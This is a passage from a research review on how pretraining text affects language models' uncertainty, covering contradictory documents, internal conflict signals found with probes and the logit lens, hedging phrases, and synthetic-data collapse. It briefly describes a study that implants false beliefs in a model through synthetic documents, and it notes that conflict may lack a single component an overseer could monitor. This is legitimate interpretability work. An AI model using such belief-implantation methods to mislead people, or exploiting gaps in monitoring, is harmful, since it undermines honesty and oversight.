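In contrast to the evidence above that exposure reduces uncertainty, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found no such benefit. The study compared 1,434 conclusions from medical abstracts in the Pile with similar sentences published after 2024, adding paraphrases of both. Seven models classified each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Six of the seven had trained on the Pile, and their accuracy on the seen and unseen sets differed by less than 1.5%.

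The near-chance scores limit what this result can show, because any benefit from earlier exposure may not be measurable when a model can't do the task. Guessing would give 25%, and the four base models scored between 17.5% and 25.1%. Their average entropy was 1.32 to 1.35, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options. Their fairly low ECE, 0.07 to 0.15, isn't evidence of useful uncertainty estimates, since their confidence was mostly between 30% and 35% regardless of the sentence.

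Even a capable model might not have benefited from having read the sentences. The abstracts contain them without their category labels, so reading them doesn't supply the answer the way reading a biography does. The models may also have retained very little. When asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, the Pile-trained models picked the original 24.8% of the time, again no better than chance. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliable memorisation took more than 100 repetitions, but they recorded only whether a sentence was in the corpus, not how often it appeared.

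Entropy differed significantly between the seen and unseen sets in four of the six Pile-trained models, possibly because those models had trained on the seen set. But it also differed significantly in the seventh model, a Qwen model that wasn't trained on the Pile. Unless Qwen's training data included the same abstracts from another source, the more likely cause is some difference between the older and newer sentences.

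## Contradictory documents and signals of internal conflict

Contradictory answers to the same question in a corpus can also make a model uncertain. Even edited text contains contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) took 700 random facts from Wikipedia, used a language model to help search the rest of the encyclopaedia for contradictions, and confirmed by hand that 23 of the facts (3.3%) were contradicted. The true share is probably higher because the search can miss some contradictions.

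*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict a model can face. In an intra-memory conflict, the model has learned both Astana and Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan and may give either one, depending on how a user phrases the question. In a context-memory conflict, it has learned Astana but the prompt says Almaty. In an inter-context conflict, two documents in the prompt disagree. Only intra-memory conflicts come directly from pretraining text, but most research concerns context-memory conflicts.

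### Adding contradictions to the training text

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created contradictory documents on a large scale for *CONFLICTBANK*. They took facts from the public database Wikidata and swapped the answer for another of the same type, for example changing Anne Hathaway's Emmy to a Hugo Award. A language model then wrote a supporting document for each version, in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or a news report. Some of the conflicting documents are plain misinformation. Others date the false claim in the future or attribute it to a different person with the same name.

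The team continued pretraining Qwen1.5-4B, Mistral-7B and a Llama model (LLaMA3-8B in the paper's setup but LLaMA2-7B in its results). It trained each model in four separate runs of 1.06 billion tokens, with original and conflicting documents in ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. It then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often the original answer was the most probable option.

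At a 2:1 ratio, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% in the Llama model and 37.6% in Mistral. It fell further as the proportion of conflicting documents rose. But when the prompt included the original document, the models chose the original answer as often as before, whatever the ratio.

The drop at 2:1 is surprisingly large. If two documents gave the original answer to each question and one gave the substitute, a model that matched those proportions would assign the original about two thirds of its probability and still rank it first. However, the ratio describes the whole mixture, so some facts may have had more false documents than true ones. The total number of tokens was also fixed, so the 2:1 run had a third less original text than the 1:0 run, which could explain some of the drop. Many of the conflicting documents also don't strictly contradict the originals. For example, a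 Hugo Award in 2033, or one for a writer who shares the actress's name, is compatible with the actress's Emmy.

Su and colleagues measured the models' behaviour and didn't examine their activations. Their results don't show whether the models became less sure. A model whose probability for the original answer dropped from 0.90 to 0.55 would count as unchanged. The sample question offers "uncertain" as an option, but the results cover only the original and substituted answers.

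The kind of contradiction probably matters as well as the amount. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, when the false solutions followed one consistent rule and made up 60% of the text, the model preferred them in 72% of pairs. When there were four different random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies. So a model may end up with two strong answers when the same alternative is repeated, but with one strong answer and many weak ones when the errors vary.

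### One person, two universities

*Where Knowledge Collides* comes closer to linking contradictory text with a model's internal state. The team wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attends the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The team continued pretraining four models on all 3,000 biographies, and trained a control copy of each model on only one biography per person. Each model and its control therefore have the same starting point and differ only in whether their training included the contradictory biographies.

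To find where the two answers compete, the team used the logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into token probabilities as if the network ended there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of these probabilities fell at the same rate in both versions until layer 40. After that, the clean version's entropy kept falling towards zero, while the other version's rose towards 1. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The team concludes that a model's predictions move towards one answer and the competing answer emerges only in the final layers.

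The logit lens is less reliable in early layers and shows only information that is already in the form of output tokens. A trained probe might find the conflict in earlier layers, but the team didn't fit one. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's output. An entropy near 1 is about what GPT-2 XL's nearly even split between the two answers implies, so its output probabilities show the same uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that contradictory documents create visible uncertainty, but it doesn't show that activations contain a conflict signal beyond that.

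The team then tested whether the late layers determine the answer. They replaced the output of one attention layer with the clean twin's output at the same point, and counted how often the model switched to the twin's answer. They also repeated the experiment with factual passages about real people, places and events, and altered copies of those passages.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-2.7B | Qwen3-4B |
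|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two planted answers | 0.43 and 0.41 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.34 and 0.35 | 0.37 and 0.37 |
| Clean twin's probability for its one answer | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Answers switched, invented people (%) | 21.4 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 58.6 |
| Answers switched, real entities (%) | 14.1 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 27.4 |

The most effective layer was among the last four in every model. The clean twins were trained on fewer biographies, which could have affected the comparison. But in two of the models, the team got almost the same results with a twin trained on extra biographies of other people.

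The clean twins' probabilities are oddly low for models with almost no entropy. Perhaps the two measurements used different prompts. Otherwise, GPT-2 XL's twin would have to put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer about a third of the time.

Interventions worked less well on real entities, probably because the models' original pretraining text already covered them, and nobody controlled how often each answer appeared there. Even the "clean" twin may have been trained on contradictory accounts. The attention head counts are consistent with this explanation. For each conflict, the team picked the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer and excluded those that supported both. This left an average of 7 to 14 heads for invented people, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 for real entities. When fewer heads support only one answer, it is harder to strengthen that answer without also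 strengthening the other.

The team also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. They replaced the outputs of heads that mattered in at least half of the cases with the clean twin's. This switched at most 51.5% of answers about invented people and 29.3% of those about real entities. The team suggests that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and the stronger one determines the answer. If so, a model may have no single component that an overseer could monitor for conflict. But the search was coarse, and different heads could still write to a shared direction that a probe could read.

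### Contradictions that don't show up as doubt

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) compared facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute, using semantic entropy as the sign of an intra-memory conflict. Entropy was typically lowest for the facts that change over time, although one would expect it to be higher there because old documents stay in the corpus alongside new ones and should contradict them. The models were also harder to persuade with a contradictory prompt on changing and disputed facts than on fixed ones.

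This doesn't refute the link between contradictory text and doubt, because the study has no count of how often each version appeared in the training text. One version of a changing fact may dominate the corpus. Documents may also contain clues, such as dates, that help a model predict which version will follow. True statements also tend to appear near other true ones, which could help in the same way.

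The order of the documents may also matter. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Unlike the invented biographies, these synthetic documents contradict what the model learned much earlier. After training, standard truth probes mostly classified the new claim as true and the old one as false, except when the new claim was absurd, such as a different law of gravity. Here, the later text seems to have replaced the earlier belief instead of leaving two equally strong ones.

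A stricter test did find traces. The team planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and trained probes to separate false from true claims on subjects the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. That success doesn't necessarily show disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the team suspects that the probes were partly detecting this. The same problem could affect a conflict probe trained on planted contradictions. The model could also still have been unsure. In one example, a different model, Qwen3-32B, mentions both baking temperatures in its reasoning before choosing the false one.

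### Scoring the conflict between two beliefs

When the prompt contradicts the model's memory, probes can detect the conflict fairly easily. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no signal of conflict in the early layers, but found that one appears before the model selects which source to use. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) locates the signal in the middle layers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 for linear probes that detect several kinds of conflict in models that process both images and text.

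These signals appear earlier in the network than the competition between two memorised universities. The different methods could explain part of the difference in depth, since probes can find information that the logit lens misses. But a detector trained on conflicts with the prompt might also fail on conflicts within the model's memory, and none of these studies tests whether it transfers.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measure conflict more directly. Suppose the prompt says that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasons towards an answer, the team takes its activations at each token and inserts them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentions Paris, the activations count as containing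 Paris. The strength of a belief at one token, $\phi$, is the share of the examined layers that contain it. The conflict between two beliefs is

$$c = \phi_1\,\phi_2\,\bigl(1 - |\phi_1 - \phi_2|\bigr)$$

If Paris has a strength of 0.8 and New York 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, about 0.38. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, about 0.02. The team averages these scores over the whole reply.

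The score is high only if both beliefs are strong at the same token, so it doesn't measure uncertainty in general. Two beliefs with strengths of 0.2 produce a score of only 0.04, although neither dominates. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday would probably score close to zero on any two dates. The method also requires researchers to name the two candidates in advance, which they often can't do when the contradiction is somewhere in a web corpus.

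The team tested whether the score predicts how Llama-3.3-70B handles false claims. They prompted the model to trust either the user or its own knowledge when the two conflicted. When told to trust the user, the model adopted the false answer in 39% of replies in the lowest third for conflict and 53% in the highest third. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11% and 7%, respectively. Higher conflict therefore went with closer adherence to either instruction. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.039). It was clearer (p = 0.003) on questions that fell in the same third under both instructions.

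The team then increased the conflict by adding activations that contain both beliefs. This changed the answer from true to false in 10.3% of replies when the instruction favoured the false answer, and in 1.4% when the instruction opposed the false answer. They interpret this as a sign that the model monitors its own conflict. A simpler explanation is that a reply that goes against its instruction is less stable to begin with, so the same intervention changes it more often.

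The team found similar trends in Qwen3-4B but left Gemma-3-27B out of this analysis because it always adopted the user's answer when told to. They didn't vary any training data. The score predicted whether a model followed its instructions, which is different from predicting whether it would be wrong without them.

### Cultural norms and differences between model families

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared a conflict signal across three model families. They wrote 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the prompt includes the false claim that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The documented norm is to wait. A model counts as resisting the false norm if its advice still follows the documented one.

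The conflict signal uses the direction in which activations after a false norm differ from activations after a true one, keeping only the part that appears when the prompt names the country. The team built it without using the models' answers. They then tested how well it predicted resistance before a model began to answer, and compared it with two classifiers trained to make that prediction.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
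|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that resist the false norm (%) | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |
| **AUROC for predicting resistance** | | | |
| Conflict signal | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.731 |
| Classifier trained on the prompt's words | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Probe trained on activations | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| **AUROC of the conflict signal for separating false norms from true ones** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
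| After fine-tuning without false norms | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| After fine-tuning that includes false norms | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In Llama and Gemma, the conflict signal is barely better than chance and worse than a classifier given only the prompt's words. In Qwen, it does slightly better than that classifier, even though only the classifier was trained on examples of resistance. Arif and colleagues conclude that all three models register some conflict, but that only in Qwen is it strong enough to affect the model's behavior.

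The comparison can't support attributing Qwen's result to its pretraining text, because the study includes only one model from each family. Qwen is also more than twice the size of Gemma and more than three times the size of Llama, and most of its layers replace standard attention with another mechanism.

The team fine-tuned each model on correct advice for 67 of the countries, with or without examples that correct a false norm. Fine-tuning with those examples raised the conflict signal's AUROC by 0.26 in Llama and 0.27 in Gemma over the original models. These gains are larger than the original gap between Qwen and the other two models, which was 0.16 to 0.18. A difference in post-training could therefore produce the whole gap, even if all three models had the same pretraining data.

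Qwen's greater resistance also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a smaller set of scenarios, it resisted 48% of false norms stated without a source, 86% of those attributed to hearsay, and 5% of those attributed to a guide to local customs. The last figure is slightly lower than for the other two models.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that training data can make an internal conflict signal much easier to read. It doesn't show whether contradictory pretraining text has a similar effect, because the added examples explicitly taught the models to correct false norms, and the conflict was between the prompt and the model's memory.

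## Hedging phrases in the corpus and the doubt behind them

Users usually see a model's words, not its activations or probabilities. Next-token training rewards a base model for using hedging phrases such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" where the writers in its corpus used them. Those writers may have hedged out of ignorance, caution or politeness, and what they didn't know may differ from what the model doesn't know.

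Even sincere hedges are vague. According to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

### Confident questions and hesitant answers

An early sign that hedges mark more than ignorance came from Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They counted phrases in the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange:

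| Occurrences per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The people asking questions, who lacked the answer, used more words of certainty than the people answering. In a sample of posts the team read, askers often used "I'm sure" while admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and answerers often used "I think" to soften an instruction or a correction.

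If questions and answers took up equal space, a phrase from the first row would come from an answer 27% of the time, and one from the second row 66% of the time. A model that uses such clues to infer the kind of text should predict better information after a hedge. GPT-3 fit this pattern, answering 47% of trivia questions correctly when the prompt began the answer with a hedge such as "I think it's", and 40% when the opening expressed certainty. The link to the corpus is only suggestive, however, because GPT-3 didn't train on the Pile, and much of the gap came from openings with verbs like "realize", which the phrase counts don't cover.

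### A model that read only Classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. The corpus contains histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras, medical texts and about 346,000 poems. They made about two and a half passes over the corpus and did no post-training, so the model's hedging can come only from next-token training on these texts.

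The team used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, as an internal signal. A perplexity of 31 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. They wrote three groups of 92 prompts. Real prompts record events such as the general Huo Qubing's march from Longxi. Fabricated prompts describe events that never happened, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. Semi-fabricated prompts add an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Mean perplexity was 31 for the real prompts, 75 for the fabricated ones and 133 for the semi-fabricated ones.

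The model's perplexity is clearly lower on prompts about real history than on fabricated ones, but the two groups overlap. Based on the reported means and spreads, perplexity would separate them with an AUROC of roughly 0.77. Phrase counts in the corpus may explain some of this separation. Complete real prompts appear at most once, but the phrase about Huo Qubing appears 40 times and the one about conquering the Arabs never appears. Perplexity also measures how surprising the prompt is, not the model's uncertainty about its own reply, and the team did not fit a probe.

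The study measured expressed doubt by sampling 30 to 50 replies to each question and searching them for phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. For example, when asked what Bitcoin is, the model described ritual jade without expressing doubt.

Chen and colleagues attribute this reversal to courtesy in the old texts, where officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. On this account, a familiar question prompts the model to repeat the formula, while a question about the internet doesn't, because it resembles nothing in the corpus. The explanation is plausible but untested. The team calculated the reported p-value of 0.023 by treating seven checkpoints of a single training run as separate observations,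 and itself calls the result suggestive. A keyword search also can't distinguish a hedge from a story in which somebody does not know something. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor, so the explanation could easily be tested by deleting the formulas and training the model again.

The team also found that during training, the ratio of perplexity on fabricated prompts to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while hedging on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%. But the ratio is based on three prompts per group, too few for even the final difference to be statistically significant.

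A lack of hedging after a false premise isn't clearly a failure either. Given a prompt in which the explorer Zhang Qian returned from India with the art of flying, the model continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." A text that opens this way is probably a legend, and hedging is rare in legends.

### English and Japanese comparisons

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on the English GPT-2 models and on rinna, a family of Japanese models of the same type. The perplexity tests used 30 prompts per group, and the hedging tests used a separate set of questions.

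| Model | Perplexity, fabricated ÷ real | Hedged replies, familiar questions (%) | Hedged replies, unfamiliar questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318M | 2.39 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, 124M | 1.70 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | 2.09 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774M | 2.47 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 2.51 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| rinna Small, 110M | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| rinna Medium, 336M | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
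| rinna 1B, 1.3B | 1.57 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

No English or Japanese model hedged at significantly different rates on familiar and unfamiliar questions. But the tests were very small, with 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions in English and five of each in Japanese. The team sampled 30 replies per question, so 0.7% in a Japanese row is a single reply. Extra samples don't make up for the shortage of questions, because replies to the same question tend to be alike. Even if no reply to any of five questions contains a hedge, up to 45% of all such questions could still produce one, at the usual 95% confidence level. In English, if half the replies to one familiar question hedged, that question alone would raise the familiar average by five points.

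A further problem with the Japanese figures is that a keyword list can easily miss the sentence-ending particles Japanese speakers often use to soften a claim, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) note in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

Chen and colleagues conclude that conventions in the training data entirely determine how often a model hedges. The table can't support this, because the models also differ in language, size, questions and keyword lists, and nobody counted the hedges in the corpora. For instance, the team attributes rinna's lack of hedges to the style of Wikipedia, but rinna also trained on web pages. The safer conclusion is that none of these small base models shows clear evidence of hedging more on questions it is less able to answer.

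Terranova and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, comparing 23 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedges and then stated percentages. Instruction tuning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of answer probabilities.

### Two kinds of doubt inside one model

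In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for expressed doubt in assistants' activations. They had another model rate how hesitant each answer sounded, then subtracted the average activations for the least hesitant cases from those for the most hesitant. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made replies more hesitant, and a direction from one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

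Hesitant wording matched semantic entropy only loosely. The average correlation was 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Mistral-7B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, though it reached 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the mismatch arises because a model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very hesitant but has low semantic entropy, since its samples all mean the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was lowest, at 0.05, on a dataset where it refused 43% of the questions.

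The team then pushed activations along the direction only as far as semantic entropy exceeded the hesitancy of the wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, average hesitancy rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers and from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), uniformly boosting 20 uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B increased hesitation more for improbable events than for probable ones. All these models had been post-trained, so the results don't show whether pretraining text created the direction.

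### Tracing a stated confidence to documents

Open corpora allow a more direct approach. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked 11 OLMo and Llama models 4,817 questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was right. For each reply, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated number.

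To estimate a document's influence, they compared two gradients. A gradient describes how small changes to a model's numbers would alter its loss on a text. If the gradients for a document and a reply point the same way, a training step on the document would also make the reply more likely. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\psi(d \mid c) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_d \rVert\, \lVert g_c \rVert}$$

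Here $g_d$ is the gradient for document $d$, and $g_c$ is the gradient for the whole exchange, which consists of the question, the answer, the request and the stated confidence $c$. The team took both gradients with respect to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens.

Each reply gives 100 pairs of one content document and one confidence document. Xia and colleagues report the ratio of pairs in which the content document scored higher to pairs in which it scored lower. The overall ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. As percentages of all pairs, ignoring ties, the results are:

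| Pairs in which the content document scored higher (%) | OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | 43 | 53 | 53 |
| Post-training documents | 44 | 63 | 55 |
| Both together | 44 | 59 | 54 |
| Both, leaving out the stated confidence | 43 | 59 | 54 |

The team concludes that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content, but 44% is not far from an even split. The last row raises a more serious doubt, because leaving out the stated confidence has only a small effect. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. But a score that explains why a model gave a confidence of 0.9 should depend on that number, and this score may mostly reflect which documents resemble the rest of the exchange.

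The search also matched words rather than meanings, and it covered only one open pretraining corpus, Dolma v1.7. To test whether the supposedly influential documents had an effect, the team would have needed to retrain a model without them, which it didn't do.

### More hedges or better-placed hedges

If models copy hedges from their corpus, adding hedged text could make them hedge more often without improving their self-knowledge. Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and hedges on 30% of its answers at random. About 18 of the hedged answers are right and 12 are wrong, so 60% are right with or without a hedge. If the model hedges at random twice as often, that percentage stays the same and its AUROC stays at 0.5. Counting hedges can't distinguish the original model from one with the same accuracy that hedges on 25 wrong answers and five right ones, which has an AUROC of 0.77.

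Psychologists use meta-d′ to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, regardless of how readily someone claims to be sure (*Rescaling confidence*, 2026). *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that models with higher scores on a related measure gained more accuracy by skipping the questions they were least sure about.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, directly tested whether it matters which questions are paired with expressions of doubt, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained one copy of the model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and to answer the rest. A second copy was trained on the same number of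 "I don't know" labels, but not only on unfamiliar questions. On new questions, the first copy said "I don't know" more often when the question was less familiar, while the second copy's rate was unrelated to familiarity. Pairing the labels with unfamiliar questions probably taught the first copy to express a signal it already had.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, compared telling models to hedge with training them on examples of well-placed hedges. Their score is 1 when the confidence expressed in an answer matches how consistently the model gives that answer, and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Three assistants scored 0.52 to 0.53 by default and 0.55 to 0.59 when told to express uncertainty. The team then sampled each model's answers, added hedges that matched their consistency and fine-tuned the model on the result.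 When the hedges were written into the sentences themselves, scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79. Because the hedges are based on consistency, a model trained this way would still express certainty about a mistake it repeats every time.

Without such training, an assistant's choice of hedge gives little detail about its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) ranked each model's hedges by the average consistency of the claims they accompanied. The rankings mostly carried over between datasets, but largely because unhedged claims were the most consistent. When unhedged claims were removed, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

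Both fine-tuning methods placed hedges according to what one particular model knew, which people writing ordinary documents can't do. An obituary writer states a birthday without a hedge because they know the date, but a model is unlikely to remember it. A forum expert may write "I think" about a command that a model probably knows because it appears in thousands of documents.

Added hedges might still help if they mark unfamiliar subjects, because a model could then lower its loss by representing how familiar a subject is. Suppose 20% of the answers in a corpus contain a hedge. If the hedges fall at random, a model can do no better than assign each answer a 20% chance of containing one, and no internal signal lowers its loss further. If they mark exactly the rarest 20% of facts, a model that tracks rarity can predict every hedge, which lowers its loss by 0.50 nats per answer.

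*I Don't Know* (2024) changes the training objective instead of the text. It adds a special token to the vocabulary and, on ordinary pretraining text, teaches the model to put probability on that token where it would otherwise make a mistake. But the probes of Cohen and colleagues did no better on a Mistral model with such a token than on the original, so expressing doubt doesn't necessarily make the internal signal easier to read.

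To test the idea on a corpus, a team could train one model on the original text, one on the text with hedges added at random, and one with the same number of hedges added only to rarely mentioned facts. If both models trained on edited text hedge more, they have copied a style. If the edits to rare facts improved where the model hedges, only the third model would hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones, including on subjects that received no added hedges. As with probes, the team would also need to compare facts mentioned about equally often.

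## Changing the share of synthetic text, textbooks and code

Developers change the mix of text in a corpus far more often than they edit wording that expresses uncertainty. They add machine-written text, favour pages that read like textbooks and decide how much code to include. Many teams have trained models on different shares of these kinds of text, but most compared only accuracy. Two of the studies below also measured confidence, one when fine-tuning models and the other in small pretrained models. None of the results comes from probing a model's activations.

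### How recycled text loses rare content

Suppose a model has learned the frequencies in its corpus perfectly, and its developers use it to write a new corpus of the same size. A fact that appeared once in the original will appear once in the new corpus on average, but the actual number varies by chance. The probability that the fact is missing is about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, compared with 5% for a fact with three mentions and less than 0.01% for one with ten. If the process repeats and each new model trains only on the latest corpus, a missing fact cannot return. About 73% of the facts that started with a single mention are gone after five rounds, and about 84% after ten.

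Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this effect widely known in 2023 and 2024 under the name model collapse. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* that rare kinds of content vanished after 5 to 10 generations when each model trained only on the previous model's output.

Common sampling settings speed up the loss. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In the invented corpus where 70% of documents name Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan and 30% name Astana, a temperature of 0.8 would raise Almaty's share to 74% in the first synthetic corpus, 79% in the second and 84% in the third. Another setting keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. If two answers had shares of 95% and 5%, this setting would remove the second answer at once.

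This could make a model overconfident even if training works perfectly. A model that fits the third synthetic corpus has 84% confidence in Almaty, although only 70% of the original documents name it. If answers that 70% of the original documents name are right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

Most synthetic text comes from assistants, whose output varies even less than that of base models. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. They warn that such narrow output feeds into the next generation of training data, but their position paper doesn't test how much this affects a later model's confidence.

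Keeping the original documents in the mixture prevents most of the damage. If every generation trains on 70% original text and 30% text sampled at a temperature of 0.8, Almaty's share levels off at about 72%. Rare facts can't disappear as long as the original documents that mention them stay in the mixture. Experiments that train each generation only on the previous model's output are therefore a poor guide to corpora that add synthetic text to web pages.

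### Fine-tuning Pythia on its own output

Du and colleagues studied mixtures of this kind and measured calibration as well as accuracy. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks: common-sense questions, school maths, factual questions, reading comprehension and Python programming. They first fine-tuned each model on ordinary examples of a task. The model then wrote new examples, including the answers, and the team fine-tuned it again on a mixture of ordinary and synthetic examples. The synthetic share ranged from 0% to 50%. In some cases, they repeated this for a second and third round with new synthetic examples.

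With 20% synthetic text, no task score was significantly lower than with none, although maths fell by 5% relative to the baseline and programming by 7%. At 30%, every score was significantly lower, with relative falls of 5% in reading comprehension, 7% in common sense, 13% in factual questions, 20% in maths and 22% in programming. Larger models appeared more robust only when losses were measured relative to the baseline. The 12-billion-parameter model lost 16% of its maths score and the smallest model lost 38%, but the losses were similar in percentage points (4.5 and 3.1) because the smallest model started at only 8.2%.

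The team's main claim about doubt is that calibration gets worse before accuracy does. It rests on these maths results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model with 30% synthetic text:

| Stage | ECE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic text | 0.08 | 24.1 |
| After round 1 | 0.14 | 23.8 |
| After round 2 | 0.21 | 21.3 |
| After round 3 | 0.28 | 18.9 |

The paper reports conflicting accuracy results for the first round. In one place, accuracy hardly changes while ECE rises by 75%. In another, accuracy is 19.3% for the same model, task, share and round. If the 19.3% figure is right, accuracy fell by a fifth in the same round that ECE rose, so the rise in ECE was not an early warning of the fall in accuracy.

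The two figures also imply different changes in the model's confidence. The paper reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 points before the synthetic text and by 11 points after the first round. With an accuracy of 23.8%, average confidence must have risen from about 29% to 35%. With an accuracy of 19.3%, it rose only to about 30%, and the gap widened mostly because the model got more answers wrong.

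The paper also describes the warning as coming two to three generations ahead in one place and one to two in another, though the table shows one at most. It reports that a 50% rise in ECE predicted a significant fall in accuracy in the next round with 91% precision and 87% recall. But only six combinations of task and synthetic share went beyond the first round, which is a small basis for such a rule. The paper also reports about 300 runs in total, around 180 of them for the first round on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Five tasks, six shares and three random seeds make only 90 runs for that round, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

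Repetition could explain part of the rise in ECE. Each round adds three more passes over the training examples, and repeated training on a small dataset can make a model overconfident even without synthetic text. Training a model on ordinary examples for all three rounds would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition, but the later rounds included only mixtures with 20% to 40% synthetic text.

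The synthetic examples were also unusually bad because the team deliberately left them unfiltered. A model that solves 24% of maths problems probably gets most of the problems it invents wrong too. If it solves the same share of those, wrong solutions make up about 23% of a mixture with 30% synthetic examples. The experiment would then largely test the effect of training on wrong answers. It also fine-tunes finished base models on particular tasks, so it doesn't show what synthetic text does in pretraining.

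### Rewritten web pages in pretraining

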